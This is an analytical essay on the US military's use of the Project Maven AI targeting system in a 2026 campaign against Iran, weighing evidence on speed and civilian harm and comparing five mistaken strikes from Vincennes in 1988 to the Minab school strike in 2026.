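The campaign against Iran in 2026 was much faster. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. It attributes this largely to AI systems, chiefly Maven. The campaign reportedly totalled about 13,500 strikes, at least 7 per cent of them on the first day.

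The opening day is weak evidence of what AI added. An attacker chooses when to begin, so staff can prepare deliberate targets for months beforehand. In 2003, staff managed more than half as many without Maven. The supply of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit in a day. Software probably makes more difference in later weeks, when staff must find new targets while the attacks continue.

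Manson attributes the rise in Maven's capacity, from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, to language models. The old capacity would almost have covered the busiest reported day, and it was far above the later pace, which one think-tank estimate put at 300 strikes a day or more. Unless officers rejected most of the targets the system processed, language models were not needed to reach that pace.

Admiral Cooper's claim that AI tools reduced work of hours or days to seconds is equally hard to use as evidence. As head of Central Command, he was in charge of the campaign and knew far more about it than any outsider, but he also had a strong reason to praise its methods during the war. His assurance that people always make the final decision does not show how long they spent on it.

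Manson's story of the Army targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" predates the war in Iran and describes one officer, whose job was to learn the system, so it doesn't show whether anyone approved targets that way in Iran. The Conversation had quoted the story from her reporting for Bloomberg by the spring of 2024. According to the same reporting, an operator could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which reduces the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. At 80 an hour, six people on 12-hour shifts could approve more than 5,000 targets a day, so a small staff could have kept pace with the system's full capacity.

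None of these accounts gives a count of civilian deaths for the whole campaign. The best-known case, the strike on the school in Minab, shows how much harm a single mistake can do but not how common mistakes were. If 1 per cent of 13,500 strikes had hit the wrong target, there would have been 135 mistakes, and at 0.1 per cent about 14. Supporters who call the campaign precise and critics who call it reckless both need the actual error rate to support their claims.

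### Records that could settle the question

To find out whether AI cueing changes civilian harm per strike, researchers would need to know, for every strike, whether software produced the tip, which model it used, and whether a person had already found the target. They would also need the logs of each review, the rules in force that day, the weapon used, and how many people lived nearby. An independent investigator would have to establish who died, using the same method for strikes with and without AI.

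Simply comparing strikes made with and without AI could still mislead. If officers use AI mostly in crowded cities, AI-assisted strikes will kill more civilians even if the software helps. Researchers could compare strikes on similar targets under the same rules. It would be better to give the software to headquarters in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting for it.

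Researchers would also have to be careful about which differences they adjust for. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 air operations, backed by a network of Arab journalists, found that night strikes caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Comparing night strikes only with other night strikes would adjust for the time of day, but it would also hide the harm caused by a program like Where's Daddy if that program leads an air force to attack people at home after dark.

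A reliable comparison also needs many strikes. Suppose civilians are harmed in 20 per cent of strikes without AI and 15 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. The Somalia comparison has 217 in total. The Iran campaign was easily large enough, provided that a fair number of its strikes did not depend on AI. Even if AI lowered the rate of civilian harm per strike, researchers would still have to weigh that against any strikes it had added.

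Some of these records may not exist. In 2024 a Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. A strike on 2 February 2024 killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked about it, a spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used" at any point. Both statements could be true, since Maven may not have helped with every target, but outsiders cannot check. Maven's part in a 2019 strike near Barisha in Syria became public only seven years later, in Manson's book. Jessica Dorsey argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

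In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The command announced 104 strikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, a faster pace than in the two years after Maven arrived.

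## Investigations of attacks that hit the wrong target

After some strikes on the wrong target, investigators obtain records that outsiders rarely see. They can then establish what the screen showed, what the operators believed, how long they had to decide, and which check should have prevented the strike. The five attacks below took place between 1988 and 2026. In the first, the crew made a mistake even though the machine's information was correct. In a later one, the machine may have started the attack.

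### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reports

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The data showed that the airliner was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code, but several of the crew had believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

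The error seems to have started with a military code that appeared briefly on one sailor's console. He had left his equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, so the code may have come from a plane on the ground. After he reported it, others interpreted their own screens to fit his report. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He relied on spoken reports of the aircraft's altitude because the large screens in front of him did not display it.

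Fogarty's findings fit poorly with algorithm aversion, which some researchers blame for the accident. The crew thought they were reporting what Aegis showed, so they did not knowingly overrule it.

### Patriot batteries: a wrong label and a minute to decide

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria for these missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no working link to the wider network, which might have corrected the mistake.

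The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Ten days later another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The units had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate was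 likely to kill someone.

### Kabul: eight hours of watching

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport, and analysts believed the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded into the car held water. An American missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

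The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but the people watching did not notice in time. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusions.

His published findings do not attribute any part of the mistake to AI, and there is no public evidence that software flagged Ahmadi. The people who made the mistake had live video and most of a working day to study it. The extra time may have made them more confident, because each new stop on Ahmadi's route looked to them like part of the plot.

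### Barisha: a detection that may have been correct

In October 2019 a farm labourer named Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends through Barisha, in Syria. About 300 metres away, US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi, who relies on Katrina Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, tore off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

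If this account is right, Maven worked as designed by detecting a vehicle that people had overlooked because most of their sensors were trained on the compound. That would count as a success in a test of the detector. But a vehicle near a raid may carry reinforcements or men on their way home, and the detection could not show which. Someone had to find out which before the attack, and the public account doesn't show how anyone tried or how long they had.

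The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. The evidence about what the commander knew is therefore some of the weakest in any of these cases, even though Barisha has the clearest reported link between a machine's cue and a strike on civilians.

### Minab: a base that became a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The fullest account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its sources, officials who took part in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry, described many small failures and no single catastrophic decision.

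The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst entered remarks about the site in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the database that the military uses to develop targets, so the remarks never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

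The New York Times has reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. Old imagery alone doesn't explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 should have shown the pitch and the walls that were already visible in 2018. If the report is right, the officials either did not look at the picture closely or did not see why it mattered.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. The Pentagon is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. MIDB holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so checking one against the other can miss errors in the database. A school recorded as a naval facility will appear on a target list but not on a no-strike list, and comparing them will show no conflict.

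Correcting such records takes a lot of work. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated records of targets there. They needed more than a year to finish the critical ones, even with new satellite images.

### The rush to finish the target list

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express, in a summary of their account, adds that the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets.

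The site was entered into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The nomination still had to pass a series of human reviews, which normally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military reportedly stayed high throughout, which would be expected if each reviewer started from the same record.

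The military can also vet a target, which means re-examining the intelligence behind it and looking at any new imagery. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Central Command, which ran the campaign, vetted targets beforehand.

Speed probably made the mistake harder to catch, but it doesn't explain why the record was wrong. The military had about seven years to act on the analyst's remarks. A slower war plan would have prevented the strike only if someone had used the extra days to check sources outside the database.

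### What people expected Maven to catch

The officials also said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often develop their own understanding of what such tools do.

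Both accounts can be true. Maven may have worked exactly as the contract required while its users believed it was running a check that nobody had requested. In studies of automation bias, this is an error of omission, because the officers took the absence of a warning as evidence that the file was sound, rather than accepting a wrong warning.

An earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), largely cleared AI. Albergotti cited former military officials and others who blamed the analysts and their outdated target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since software can compare satellite images and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings showed it.

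He is right that people created the bad record and that software could have helped to find it. But according to the later account, AI played a part that he did not consider. Albergotti explained that human reviewers look over deliberate targets in the last day or two before a strike and usually send anomalies for a detailed computer comparison of images. The computer would therefore have compared the images only if a reviewer had become suspicious, but the officials said some reviewers were relying on the computer to alert them to problems.

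### The reviewers who were no longer there

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. These teams help draw up no-strike lists that include schools, and work with commanders to make sure targets are military sites, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

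Hvylya, citing The Economist, gives a different figure for Central Command, putting the team at a third of its former strength. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the command refilled a few posts during the war, so the two figures may differ because they describe different months.

In a 12-hour day, ten people could review each of 1,000 targets for about seven minutes, long enough to look up the site on a public map, while one person would have 43 seconds per target. No one on the team reviewed Minab, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

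It's uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. The team usually maps the civilian environment around a target, which seems a good way to spot a school with a football pitch. But a reviewer who trusted the database might have mapped the houses near the "naval facility" without questioning whether it was one.

### How many people died

The reported death toll for Minab quickly rose above what investigators could later support. According to Airwars (2026), the local governor announced 51 dead pupils within hours of the strike, and the education ministry gave 149 the next day. Iranian state media put the total at 168 people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. In April, the local prosecutor reduced the official figure to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus, but Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near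 End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The explosions left many bodies unidentifiable at first, which probably explains some of the confusion.

Airwars itself counted at least 157 dead and identified all of them by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. An older passage on the same page, written before the researchers had matched more names to independent sources, gives a minimum of 152 dead, including 117 children. The count of 157 is the best supported and differs from the prosecutor's by one.

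### Negligence or recklessness

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The missiles therefore did not stray from the base next door, and more accurate ones would not have helped.

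The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's finding that the United States struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. This is a claim of recklessness, which is more serious than negligence. It is hard to reconcile with the reported confidence inside Central Command, because people who are sure that a building is a naval facility are not aware of a substantial risk that it is a school. The analyst who wrote the remarks in 2019 may have been aware of such a risk, but did not approve the strike. The most important question the Pentagon's report could settle is whether anyone who did approve it had doubts.

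The two accounts also differ on the target. According to the same article, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead described an uncorrected entry for a military facility. Planners could have had both kinds of intelligence, but they would have needed to check the commander's location that morning for the first and the building's use over the previous nine years for the second.

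The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reported that Admiral Cooper of Central Command had told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. The UN experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and an active base around the school would not make the school a target. Just Security argues that the naval base was a military objective but that the school, once converted and walled off, was not, regardless of how confidently the Defense Intelligence Agency had classified it.

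The Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months, according to the officials. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A month after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released it. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The Senate's draft would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the department releases information about its operations, according to Stassis's *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration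 From NDAA*.

Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the details about Maven come from unnamed officials with inside knowledge of the inquiry. Those officials chose what to disclose, and nobody outside can check their account against the evidence.

### Tools that recheck the record

After the Minab attack, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon introduced its own effort to use AI agents for similar checks. One idea is to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

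Such a tool is worth having even if its flags are often wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 target records are out of date, and the tool flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 585 records, 495 of them false alarms. Reviewing all 585 at ten minutes each would take about 98 hours, or less than one 12-hour day for ten people.

A checking tool's sources matter more than its software. A tool that rereads MIDB will find the same entry for a naval facility. It would need access to the unconnected notes, recent images or the public internet to have a good chance of catching the error at Minab. It would also miss ten of the 100 bad records in this example, and officers might treat those ten as verified. Some officers expected Maven to flag stale files before it had that function, so they may trust it even more now.

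The public reports don't give the number of anomalies that Palantir's tool has found, or how many it missed.

### The five failures compared

| Case | What the machine showed | What people believed | Time to decide | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An airliner, climbing | A fighter was descending to attack | Under 4 minutes | Comparing spoken reports with the recorded altitude |
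| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The label was right | About 1 minute | Identification signals and a link to the wider network |
| Kabul, 2021 | Live drone video, with no documented AI | An aid worker was a bomber | About 8 hours | Someone to challenge the theory and look for children |
| Barisha, 2019 | Reportedly, a vehicle people had missed | The vehicle was a threat | Not public | Establishing who was inside |
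| Minab, 2026 | A facility with an old military classification | The record was current | Days for the whole list, after years of missed corrections | Updating the database, or checking outside it |

More accurate recognition software would clearly have helped in only one of these cases, the Tornado. Aegis already had the right data, and Maven's reported detection in Barisha was accurate, though limited. The mistake in Kabul was about what a man was doing, and the mistake in Minab was about what a building was for. A detector cannot easily infer either from shape.

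More time does not always prevent errors, but it helps when it brings in new evidence or a person willing to disagree. Another minute might have saved the Tornado and possibly the airliner. In Kabul, however, people had hours and used them to build up a false story, and several reviews over several years failed to correct the record for Minab.

The cases also give some support to the argument for more software in targeting. A program could have warned Captain Rogers that his crew was reporting a descent while the radar recorded a climb. Another could have flagged the child in Kabul or the playground in Minab. Such programs would check for reasons not to fire rather than nominate targets.

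### Failures and the human baseline

All five cases are on record because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen. An air force could study 100 mistaken strikes in detail and still not know whether they came from a total of 1,000 strikes or 100,000. Cases in which an officer caught the machine's mistake, or the machine alerted an officer to their own, rarely lead to a public inquiry.

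Some wrong strikes are never investigated. On the day of the Minab attack, a missile hit a sports hall in the Iranian town of Lamerd where a girls' volleyball team was practising. The UN mission attributed this strike to the United States too, and Central Command denied it. Cooper told Congress that the military was not investigating any reports of civilian casualties apart from Minab, according to Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026).

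To judge whether AI makes misidentification more common, researchers also need to know how often people misidentify targets without it. Much of the best work is by Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation near Washington that advises the US military. The estimate that misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan is based on his research. Most of those misidentifications cannot be blamed on AI, because Project Maven began only in 2017.

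Other investigators have found very different shares, though in different wars. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times examined Pentagon files on the air war against Islamic State. The military blamed misidentification for only 4 per cent of the cases in which it admitted harming civilians. At the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The gap suggests that armed forces tend to miss their own misidentifications, perhaps because officers who were sure that a house was an enemy base go on believing it after they have destroyed it.

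These figures are shares of the harmful strikes, not of all strikes. If one strike in ten harms civilians and half of those result from misidentification, 5 per cent of all strikes hit the wrong target. If only one in 100 harms civilians, the share falls to 0.5 per cent.

A 2017 investigation by Khan and Anand Gopal comes closer to a true rate because they did not start from known failures. They went to parts of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held and tried to find every air strike there. About one in five of the 103 strikes they found had killed civilians, and in about half of those they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. So roughly one strike in ten killed civilians with no apparent military target, though with so few strikes the true rate could be from 5 to 17 per cent. Khan and Gopal could not see the intelligence behind each attack, so some targets may have existed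 without leaving a trace.

If the roughly 13,500 strikes on Iran had matched that rate, about 1,350 of them would have killed civilians at places with no apparent military target. Iranian opposition media have documented 1,701 civilian deaths in the whole war, according to Reason, and 157 of those would be from Minab. The true number is probably higher, but the rate of such strikes was probably lower in Iran than in northern Iraq. AI may be part of the reason. Another may be that many of the targets in Iran were fixed military sites, whereas Islamic State fought from inside towns.

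The Pentagon could replace this guesswork with a random sample. If independent investigators examined 500 of the 13,500 strikes and found that five had hit the wrong target, the true rate would probably lie between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent.
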